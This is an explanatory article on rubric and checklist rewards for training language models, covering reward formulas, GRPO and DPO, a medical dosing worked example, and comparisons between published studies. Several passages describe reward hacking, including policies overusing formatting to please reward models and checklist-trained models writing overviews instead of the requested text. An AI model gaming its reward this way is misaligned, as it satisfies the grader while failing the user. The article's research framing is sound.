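# Rubric and checklist rewards for training language models on open-ended tasks

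## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric rewards are a way of training language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. For each training prompt, an expert or another language model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Researchers call it a checklist when its items are yes/no questions. The model in training answers the prompt, a second model scores the answer against the rubric, and training adjusts the first model to raise that score. Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models, and since 2025 they have used them widely to train new ones.

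Researchers disagree about whether rubrics work better than older kinds of reward and about who should write the rubrics. Some have found that rubric scores rose while the answers got worse. Much of the disagreement stems from how the score is produced and what the training algorithm does with it.

### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy generates answers, a separate procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The designers' goals influence the policy almost entirely through this reward.

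The clearest rewards come from an exact check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't. For a programming task, the code can be run against a set of tests. These are called verifiable rewards, and they produced the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. They don't work when there is nothing to check the answer against. Lambert contrasts the primes question with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. Even where a check exists, it usually covers only the outcome. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric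 research, points out that a right answer earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

For open-ended prompts the standard tool has been the preference reward model. People (or another model) look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a model to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the pick. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

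P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A wins about 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, and about 88% if it is 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Once trained, such a model can score any answer to any prompt. But it gives no reasons for its scores, and it has to infer what people liked only from which answers they chose. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual complaints: preference reward models need large numbers of comparisons, and they tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. If the better answers in the comparisons also tend to be longer, for example, length predicts people's choices quite well, and nothing in the data marks it as the wrong thing to learn. The study comes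 from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and so has an interest in rubrics as an alternative.

A developer can also skip the comparisons and prompt a capable language model to grade the answers, which is called a holistic judge. In the very simple version that Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline, the judge gets the question and the answer and returns a rating from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Lambert reprints a more careful prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge not to favour longer answers. These instructions aren't specific to the question, so a judge grading an answer about blood acidity has to rely on its own medical knowledge, decide how much each omission matters, and then apply the same standard to the next answer. Lambert adds that prompted judges tend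 to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks for reward models.

A partial remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and have it rate the response against that answer. Gunjal and colleagues used this method as a second baseline. The reference answer supplies the facts, but the judge still has to determine which of them matter.

### From criteria to a number

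The word "rubric" comes from education, where it covers anything from one overall grade to a long list of separate points. Chen and colleagues define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria. In the finest-grained kind, which they call atomic, each criterion is a single proposition that is either true or false of the answer. Most rubric rewards work this way, so the model that checks the answer, called the grader, judges whether the answer meets each criterion, not how well it does so.

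This breaks the judgement into smaller pieces, some of which are nearly factual, though it doesn't make the judgement objective. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a simple program could almost check. Another requires the answer to convey intrigue and mystery, which remains a matter of taste.

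To turn the verdicts into a reward, each criterion gets a weight: positive for something a good answer should contain, negative for a fault. The grader returns 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, write the reward as

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria that fit the answer) / (sum of all positive weights)

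An answer with every virtue and no faults scores 1. Faults subtract, so a bad enough answer can end up below zero.

Gunjal and colleagues use a slightly different convention, dividing by the sum of all the weights. They phrase faults positively so that scores run from 0 to 1. For example, a criterion about spreading misinformation becomes "the response avoids misinformation", with a positive weight, and an answer that spreads misinformation doesn't earn that weight. The same answer can get different scores under the two conventions, so raw scores from different papers may not be comparable.

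The verifiable reward is a special case of the rubric reward. If a rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, and an exact match against the known answer replaces the grader, the formula returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the prime-number example. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues make this point, and it explains why rubrics fit so easily into training systems built for mathematics and code, where only the scoring function has to change. However, an exact match against a correct key is hardly ever wrong, whereas a language model checking whether an answer "explains" something sometimes will be.

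Gunjal and colleagues use the term explicit aggregation for scoring each criterion separately and then adding up the scores. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the answer and the whole rubric in one prompt, with criteria labeled as Essential or Optional, for example, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The prompt closely resembles the holistic judge's, but adds the rubric and an instruction to rate the answer by how well it satisfies the rubric.

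Explicit aggregation requires more grading, but it shows developers exactly which criteria an answer failed. The medical rubrics in the study average 7.5 criteria, and the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, so explicit aggregation takes about 120 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 ratings for implicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation doesn't record which criteria an answer failed, but nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the grader can treat one serious error as decisive. Gunjal and colleagues got somewhat better results with implicit aggregation, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

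### A worked example: sodium bicarbonate

A rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print in full shows where the brittleness might come from. The prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg in the first four hours. His blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit (a measure of acid build-up) of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. According to the reference answer, the usual formula multiplies the base deficit by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. But correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the recommended dose for the first four hours is only about 150 mEq.

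OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers like this one. This rubric has six positive criteria, weighted 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3 (22 in total), and one fault, weighted −1. The table shows this rubric applied to four invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
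| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Writes out the arithmetic, then gives the reduced dose | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fault: does not mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | yes | no | no | no |
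| Reward | | 15/22 | 22/22 | 10/22 | 5/22 |

Answer A gets the dose right and shows the working, but it never explains why the dose is so much smaller than the formula suggests. It collects 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 16, loses 1 for the fault, and scores 15/22, or 0.68. (In their own runs with explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these numbers with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for a fault avoided. On that scale A would score 0.64.)

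The dose criterion specifies 150 mEq rather than "a safe dose" because Gunjal and colleagues want every criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without specialist knowledge. Since the rubric supplies the medical knowledge, a cheap model can do the grading. But if the figure in the reference answer is wrong, training will push the policy towards that wrong figure.

Answer C applies the formula, notes how ill the patient is, mentions that overcorrection is risky, and then recommends the full 780 mEq anyway. Answer D only recommends 150 mEq and briefly warns about correcting too fast. C scores twice as much as D, even though its dose is more than five times the recommended one. The instructions for writing the rubrics define an Essential criterion as one without which the response is invalid, but a weighted sum can't mark a response as invalid. An answer with the wrong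 dose loses 5 points out of 22, and it can make up for them with points from other criteria. A grader using implicit aggregation could give C a very low rating, but it might not. Other designs address the problem directly. For example, Chen and colleagues describe a system called Rubicon that includes veto mechanisms.

### What the training algorithm does with the score

Most of the work on rubric rewards feeds the score into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. Older methods often train an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO does without it by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

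advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the policy wrote all four answers in the table. Their rewards have a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the advantages are about 0.32 for A, 1.43 for B, −0.48 for C and −1.27 for D. The optimiser then makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to their advantages. It limits the size of each update, and the standard version also penalises drifting too far from the starting model. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on groups of 16 answers graded by GPT-4o-mini.

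The update discourages D, the terse answer with the right dose, more than twice as strongly as C, which has the dangerous dose. The optimiser receives only one number per answer, with no record of which criteria produced it. As Zhang and colleagues note, every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. So D's correct recommendation of 150 mEq becomes less likely along with the rest of D, and A's lack of explanation becomes slightly more likely along with its correct dose. Over many groups this should partly average out, since answers with the right dose will consistently earn those 5 points while their other features vary. But it's still a noisy way to learn criteria that the rubric states quite precisely.

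GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so anything that all the answers share has no effect on the advantages. Suppose the rubric had another criterion, worth 3 points, that all four answers met, such as mentioning sodium bicarbonate. The rewards would become 18/25, 25/25, 13/25 and 8/25. The mean would rise from 13 to 16 points, but the answers would still be 2 and 9 points above it and 3 and 8 below. Dividing by 25 instead of 22 shrinks these gaps and the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the advantages don't change. Zhang and colleagues call such criteria saturated. A criterion that no answer meets has no effect either, for the same reason.

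By the same arithmetic, the choice between the two scoring conventions affects how to read the scores but not training with standard GRPO, as long as the weights keep their size. If the criterion instead rewards the absence of the fault, with a weight of +1, B, C and D each gain a point and A no longer loses one. Every score rises by exactly one point, so the advantages stay the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify minor differences between answers. Suppose the policy has improved, so that three of its answers now meet every criterion except the optional remark about severe acidosis, and a fourth meets them all. The rewards are 20/22 for each of the three and 22/22 for the fourth, which give advantages of about −0.58 and 1.73. The answer with the extra 2-point remark is therefore reinforced more strongly than the perfect answer was in the original group. A criterion's weight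 matters only relative to the other criteria on which the answers still differ, and late in training those may be mostly minor. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division but learns less from hard prompts where only a few answers succeed.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal. This is common with verifiable rewards, because answers often tie when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. A rubric with seven weighted criteria produces many values between 0 and 1, so ties are rarer and imperfect answers can still be ranked against each other. Rubrics have this practical benefit whether or not their criteria are the right ones.

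### From fixed principles to prompt-specific lists

Steering a model by written criteria predates rubric rewards. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described training a less harmful assistant from a short list of principles, without any human labels for harms. As Lambert explains, a model used the principles to criticise and revise answers, and to choose between pairs of answers. The list was the same for every prompt, and the choices served as preference data for the usual kind of training. Lists written for a single prompt first became common in evaluation. *InFoBench* (2024) used yes/no questions written by hand for each instruction. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions, according to *TOWER* (2024), a later work on weighting such questions. A model's score is the share of requirements that its answers meet, which is the rubric formula with every weight equal. Chen and colleagues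 trace the next steps through TICK (2024), in which a model turns each instruction into a checklist, and HealthBench (2025), a medical test with criteria written by physicians. Lambert dates the spread into training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers were looking for something close to a verifiable reward for prompts without a verifiable answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared in 2025, as did a method that extracts checklists from users' instructions and trains on them.

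## The case for rubrics over preference reward models

Advocates claim that rubrics give a better training signal than preference reward models and, separately, that they give a better signal than holistic judges. Most of the early evidence comes from two studies that appeared in July 2025. One compares checklists with both alternatives, and the other, by Gunjal and colleagues, compares rubrics only with holistic judges.

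### The advocates' argument

Preference reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' habits, and training then exploits these mistakes. If the reward model slightly overvalues bullet points, the optimiser will push the policy to use more and more of them, until the answers look unlike anything the annotators compared. The measured reward rises while the answers fail to improve, or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes a way of generating rubrics, describes the Bradley-Terry reward function as a black box and argues that optimising it inherently invites reward hacking.

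A policy can exploit a reward even when people can read its criteria, but readable criteria help developers diagnose the problem. If the score rises suspiciously fast, they can look up which criteria account for the rise.

A holistic judge isn't trained on people's choices, but it has to determine the criteria for a good answer itself. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to the "generator-verifier gap". Feedback from a model is most useful when checking an answer is easier than writing one. A judge that gets only the question and the answer must first work out what a good answer would contain, which is a large part of writing one, so much of the advantage disappears. Giving the judge a few fixed principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, solves this only if they cover everything that matters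 for every prompt.

A rubric lists what matters for a particular prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues use the example of someone with soy and gluten allergies who asks for a vegan meat substitute and a one-sentence explanation that is factual and funny. A reward model trained on general preferences might favour a longer answer with several options. A holistic judge might give high marks to a witty recommendation of seitan, which is mostly wheat gluten. A checklist for this prompt would include the question of whether the food is free of soy and gluten, and the grader would only have to answer it.

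In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue for rubrics mainly on the grounds that separate criteria give imperfect answers partial credit. Their grader also sees source material that the policy never sees, which almost guarantees that checking an answer is easier than writing one.

Gunjal and colleagues suggested that discrete, readable criteria may be harder to exploit than a learned score. They did not run controlled tests of this, which they listed as a limitation of the study.

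### Writing checklists from flawed answers

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). At least some of the work was done at Apple, which doesn't sell training data or expert labour. They define a checklist as a set of questions for which a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. In training they use a weighted average instead, so a response can fail one requirement and still beat the one it is compared with.

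The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to turn the instruction into questions. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the direct method, and they worried that it mostly repeats the instruction. If a user asks for a friendly email declining an invitation, the questions will be whether the text is an email, is friendly and declines the invitation.

An alternative way to write a checklist starts from attempts at the task. Four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each answer the instruction, with varying quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads these answers and writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The reasoning is that a requirement is anything whose absence makes an answer fail, and failures are easier to list with some flawed answers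 at hand.

To compare the two methods, Viswanathan and colleagues graded checklists for 50 instructions by hand. The candidate-based checklists scored 90 for atomicity (testing one thing per question), against 68 for the direct ones, and the graders preferred them overall in 56% of cases against 38%. GPT-4o graded checklists for 500 instructions and also chose the candidate-based ones more often, by 51% to 41%. The human graders rated the candidate-based checklists as more comprehensive (82 against 74), but GPT-4o rated them as less so (65 against 69). The candidate-based checklists therefore seem more focused, but it's unclear whether they are more complete.

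Viswanathan and colleagues then produced candidate-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They kept only short, non-toxic conversations in English.

In early experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes gave a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, as if a user had asked for a story and received a description of one. An overview can touch on every item of a checklist, and Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking. In response, they added the same "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

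They give no figures for how often the problem occurred before or after this change. The remedy is also slightly at odds with the case for prompt-specific criteria, because a generic criterion had to supply something the checklists had left out, which was so basic that nobody would think to write it down for a particular prompt.

### From checklist scores to training pairs

The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. It wrote two answers to each instruction, using a high sampling temperature to make them differ. The 72B model then graded both answers on each checklist item, from 0 to 100 rather than yes or no. It graded each item 25 times so that the average would be less noisy than a single score.

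Language models are poor at some checks that are easy for a program, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so for such items a model also wrote a short checking program. Its instructions allow a program only where it can verify the requirement exactly, and recommend declining 95% of the time. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and this is averaged with the grader's score. If the program finds only two Rs but the grader gives 80, the item gets 40.

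Each answer's total score is the weighted average of its item scores. Viswanathan and colleagues then kept the 40% of pairs whose two answers differed most on at least one item, since a model learns little from near-identical answers. This filter doesn't seem to explain their results, because selecting pairs by the difference in total score worked about as well, and so did discarding only 20% of pairs. Discarding 90% made the results much worse.

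The higher-scoring answer in each remaining pair became the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one, for training by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy on a fixed set of such pairs, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers. It reuses the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of a reward model's score it puts

r(answer) = β × log(probability of the answer under the current policy / its probability under the starting policy)

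Training then raises the formula's probability that the chosen answer wins. At the start both ratios are 1, both scores are 0, and the formula gives 50%. Suppose the policy later makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the scores become 0.23 and −0.23, and the formula gives about 61%. As this figure approaches 100%, the pair influences the policy less. With a larger β, smaller changes in the ratios bring the figure near 100%, so the policy stays closer to where it started.

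DPO uses only which of the two answers won, so the checklist's fine-grained scores are used to pick winners and filter pairs, but not in the DPO training itself. Unlike in the GRPO training described earlier, the policy in RLCF never gets feedback on answers it writes during training. It therefore has fewer chances to find weaknesses in the checklists, which makes the early trouble with overviews more striking.

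Grading took about four days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while training took roughly three hours. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to five cut grading time by more than half and kept much of the benefit, though gains on one of the harder benchmarks became less consistent.

### Checklists against two reward models

To compare rewards, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the instructions and the DPO procedure the same and changed the source of the scores that decide which answer is preferred. Two of the alternatives were the preference reward models Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard in July 2025, and the smaller ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked 24th. Another used the same 72B model as a holistic judge, with a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples but no checklist. In the last, the 72B model rated four fixed qualities (instruction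 following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), following the UltraFeedback method.

They tested the results on five benchmarks. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, such as formatting rules. InFoBench uses the hand-written questions mentioned earlier. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction level by level, and the score reported here is how often an answer satisfies all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. Both also have a variant that corrects for superficial features, style in Arena-Hard and length in AlpacaEval.

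| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | 72B judge, no checklist | 72B judge, four fixed qualities | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
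| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 |

(Two of these published averages don't match the detailed scores printed beside them. Skywork's four IFEval scores average 76.4, and the FollowBench scores for the four fixed qualities average 70.1. RLCF leads on both benchmarks either way.)

RLCF is the only method that improved on the starting model in every row. This helps developers who want to avoid regressions, but it's a narrower finding than the study's title suggests. RLCF beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench, which is itself a checklist test and so very close to what RLCF trains for. On IFEval, RLCF gained 1.3 points over the starting model, but Viswanathan and colleagues note that their models varied moderately on this benchmark and that slight differences are probably noise. FollowBench provides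 better evidence, because RLCF gained 3.9 points there while both reward models scored below the starting model.

Skywork did better than RLCF on ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval it raised the win rate by 11.3 points, against 2.7 for RLCF, and ArmoRM also slightly beat RLCF. Longer answers explain part of Skywork's gain, but after correcting for length it is still 5.3 points, against 0.9 for RLCF. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style makes Skywork's gain larger, so the reward model had learned more from people's choices than to favor length and formatting.

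Viswanathan and colleagues think that checklists help because they make the policy attend to the whole instruction. They point to FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer should cover. For example, a question about how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates includes the constraint that the answer should consider inflation. RLCF raised the score on such constraints from 60.0 to 66.4, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8.

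Another result in the same comparison makes this explanation hard to trust. When Viswanathan and colleagues removed the checking programs and kept the grader, the content score fell to 55.2, below the starting model. The programs check only things like syntax and keywords, so removing them should have little effect on whether an answer considers inflation. The scores for individual types of constraint may just be very noisy.

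Checklists also helped less when training started from the base model, before any instruction training. RLCF improved that model on most measures, but its FollowBench score was only 51.7, compared with 55.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations. Removing the checking programs from RLCF raised the FollowBench score to 55.3 and also improved the Arena-Hard score. The main results therefore apply most clearly to a model that can already follow instructions.

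### The same judge without a checklist

The most informative control in the study is the 72B judge without a checklist. Skywork differs from RLCF in model size and training as well as in the kind of reward, so if RLCF beats Skywork, the reason could be that a 72B model judges answers better than a 27B one. The judge without a checklist is the same 72B model that RLCF uses, so model size can't explain a difference between those two.

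RLCF beat training on the holistic judge's scores in every row of the table, by 8.0 points on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench and 7.4 on AlpacaEval, where checklists did poorly against the reward models. On most of the benchmarks, training on those scores made the policy worse than no further training.

One published example shows how this can happen. The instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a garbled string in several languages. The holistic judge gave both an average of 100. With a checklist that asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the same model gave the correct answer 95.2 and the garbled one 0. Skywork also distinguished the two answers, but it gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense", which the checklist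 grader scored at 97.3 and 96.6. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their point, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

The control differs from RLCF in more than the checklist. RLCF also had the checking programs, and its grader produced 25 scores per item instead of 25 for the whole answer, so it used several times as much computation. The programs can't explain the whole difference, at least on FollowBench, where RLCF without them still scored 73.8 against the holistic judge's 70.3. The study didn't measure how much the extra computation matters, which would require giving the holistic judge as many samples as the checklist grader used in total.

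On some benchmarks, rating four fixed qualities gives results between those of one overall rating and a checklist for each instruction. On InFoBench, with the same 72B model as the judge, the trained policy scored 76.1 with the overall rating, 80.0 with the four qualities, and 84.1 with the checklists. This suggests that splitting the judgement into parts helps by itself, and that fitting those parts to the prompt helps further. Scores don't follow the same order on IFEval, and on length-controlled AlpacaEval the four qualities gave better results than the checklists.

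How the checklist is made also matters. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained on checklists from the direct method, the InFoBench score was just as high (84.3), but all four IFEval scores fell below those of the starting model, as they did with the holistic judge. FollowBench rose by only 1.4 points. One of their explanations is that a checklist copied from the instruction gives an instruction-trained model little new information.

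They also trained the policy to imitate the 72B model's answers, to check whether the gains came only from exposure to a larger model. This training lowered the policy's InFoBench score to 73.5 and its Arena-Hard win rate from 51.3 to 32.6.

### Predicting preferences is a different task

RewardBench tests reward models without training a policy. Each item pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. Checklists did worse here than their training results would suggest. On reasoning, they were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. On difficult chat prompts, they scored 80.7%, above ArmoRM's 76.8% but below Skywork's 89.9%. On safety, they scored 71.4%, while both reward models exceeded 90%. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training. The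 checklists in this test were also at a disadvantage because the model that wrote them had no candidate answers to work from.

The reward models were better at recognising which answer people prefer, but the policies trained with them were worse at following detailed instructions. Other researchers had already found that a reward model's accuracy on preference benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Part of the reason may be that training involves different comparisons. In RLCF, both answers come from the same model, and the differences between them can be subtle.

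More recent rubric systems have closed much of the gap in accuracy. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which uses rubrics to compare pairs of answers, reports an average of 89.4 across several preference benchmarks with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. This is 5.1 points above Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest open reward model in the comparison. The lead was 2.7 points on a test that uses answers generated by policies, which is closer to training conditions. The rubric system still trailed on the second version of RewardBench. Because its judge is so large, it's unclear how much of the overall lead is due to the rubrics.

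### Rubrics as rewards for medicine and science

RLCF did not establish whether checklists also work when the policy learns from its own new answers throughout training. Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this with GRPO in two specialist fields.

Gunjal and colleagues assembled 20,166 medical prompts, about half of them on diagnosis, and 20,625 science prompts, mostly in chemistry and physics. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote the science ones. Both worked from reference answers in the source datasets, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for expert guidance. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps in each field.

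Gunjal and colleagues evaluated the medical model on the 5,000 clinical conversations in HealthBench. For science, they used GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions. The best rubric method, implicit aggregation, beat the holistic judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 25 to about 33. In the first version of the study, they reported a gain of up to 28% on a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench.

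The gain is larger on HealthBench, but that benchmark also scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so the smaller gain there can't come from learning what a grader model favors. Gunjal and colleagues chose the science prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subject areas, but they did so for every method they trained. They averaged accuracy over ten runs of the test with the answer choices in different orders, which doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

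The medical result also required some transfer between kinds of prompt. HealthBench consists of conversations, while *ClinAlign* (2026), a later study of training on clinicians' preferences, describes the medical training set as mainly exam-style questions. It also criticises the set for lacking a basis in physicians' real-world expertise.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when trained with the holistic judge, 31.7% when that judge also saw the reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without the reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written from it. Rubrics by physicians did about as well as the model-written rubrics based on reference answers. So a rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points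 on their own, and together they added 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the judge with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

Since o3-mini wrote the rubrics in that experiment, some of the gain might have come from a stronger model's knowledge. This is less likely given another set of runs, in which GPT-4o-mini, the usual grader, wrote the rubrics itself without reference answers and the policy scored 32.7%. As in RLCF, the same model appears to give considerably better rewards when it first writes down what to look for.

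None of these runs used a preference reward model, so the study supports the claim that rubrics improve on a holistic judge but doesn't test rubrics against preference reward models. A Scale AI web page that markets the method to businesses describes the two judges that gave ratings as "preference-based baselines", but neither judge learned from preference data.

The same page reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics on 51 legal cases beat GPT-4.1 at predicting outcomes, by 79.49% to 76.92%. Scale says the test set had 41 cases, but these percentages correspond to 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, which would make the reported advantage a single case.

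### Generic rubrics and small graders

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed rubric for every prompt. Its four equally weighted criteria were that the response be correct, complete, concise and practically helpful. The resulting policy did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements and common mistakes that a general list can't cover.

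The sodium bicarbonate question shows why. The first criterion on the fixed list is that the response has no factual errors, but the grader has to know the right dose to judge that. Splitting the judgement into four parts doesn't make this part, the hardest, any easier.

Prompt-specific rubrics can supply such knowledge, so they should be most useful to weak graders. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. They took physician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 make each one subtly worse, for example by removing a safety warning. Graders of various sizes then rated both versions. Rubrics helped all of them rate the original higher, and the smallest graders improved most. The comparison may be slightly circular if the rubrics came from the same approved answers the graders were supposed to prefer, but rubrics written without reference answers also helped, though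 less.

The pattern is less clear in actual training, where the claim that small graders benefit more depends on one 7B model. With Qwen-7B as the grader, the rubric-trained policy scored 26.7% and the policy trained on the same grader's holistic ratings scored 22.0%, the largest gap of the four graders tested. The rubric-trained policy led by 0.1 points with the 14B grader (25.0% to 24.9%), 0.8 points with the 32B grader (26.2% to 25.4%) and 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini (27.9% to 25.3%).

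Graders that use little compute would matter even more for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. *CM2* (2026) extends checklist rewards to models that use software tools over several turns of conversation. A model writes the checklists by working backwards from existing records of completed tasks, for about $0.10 per record. During training, a grader checks the policy's progress against the current turn's checklist at every step, so the number of grading calls grows with the length of the task.

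## The case for rubrics written by experts

A rubric can supply knowledge the grader lacks, such as the 150 mEq dose in the sodium bicarbonate example. But a grader that relies on the rubric for knowledge can't detect when the rubric is wrong or leaves out something important. Some researchers therefore argue that experts should write the criteria, at least in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Much of the evidence comes from Scale AI and Surge AI, which both sell expert-written data.

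### What experts add to a prompt

Professional questions usually leave out most of what a good answer needs. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning from Scale AI, includes an example from a lawyer in New Hampshire. The lawyer's client used his phone to record a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound, and the lawyer asks for the best defence strategy before trial.

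The expert's rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals court ruling on recording the police. It gives 8 for recognising that the charge requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. Mentioning another case, *State v. Gerring*, counts as a fault. Someone without legal training could check whether an answer cites *Glik*, but wouldn't know to include it in the rubric or that it matters much more than the suggestion about the prosecutor.

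Advocates doubt that models can fill these gaps reliably. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Surge AI, argues that model-written rubrics tend to miss what the user actually wants. A model's criteria may also favour its own answers. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier benchmark of research reports for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers, and on which it then scored far higher than the other models.

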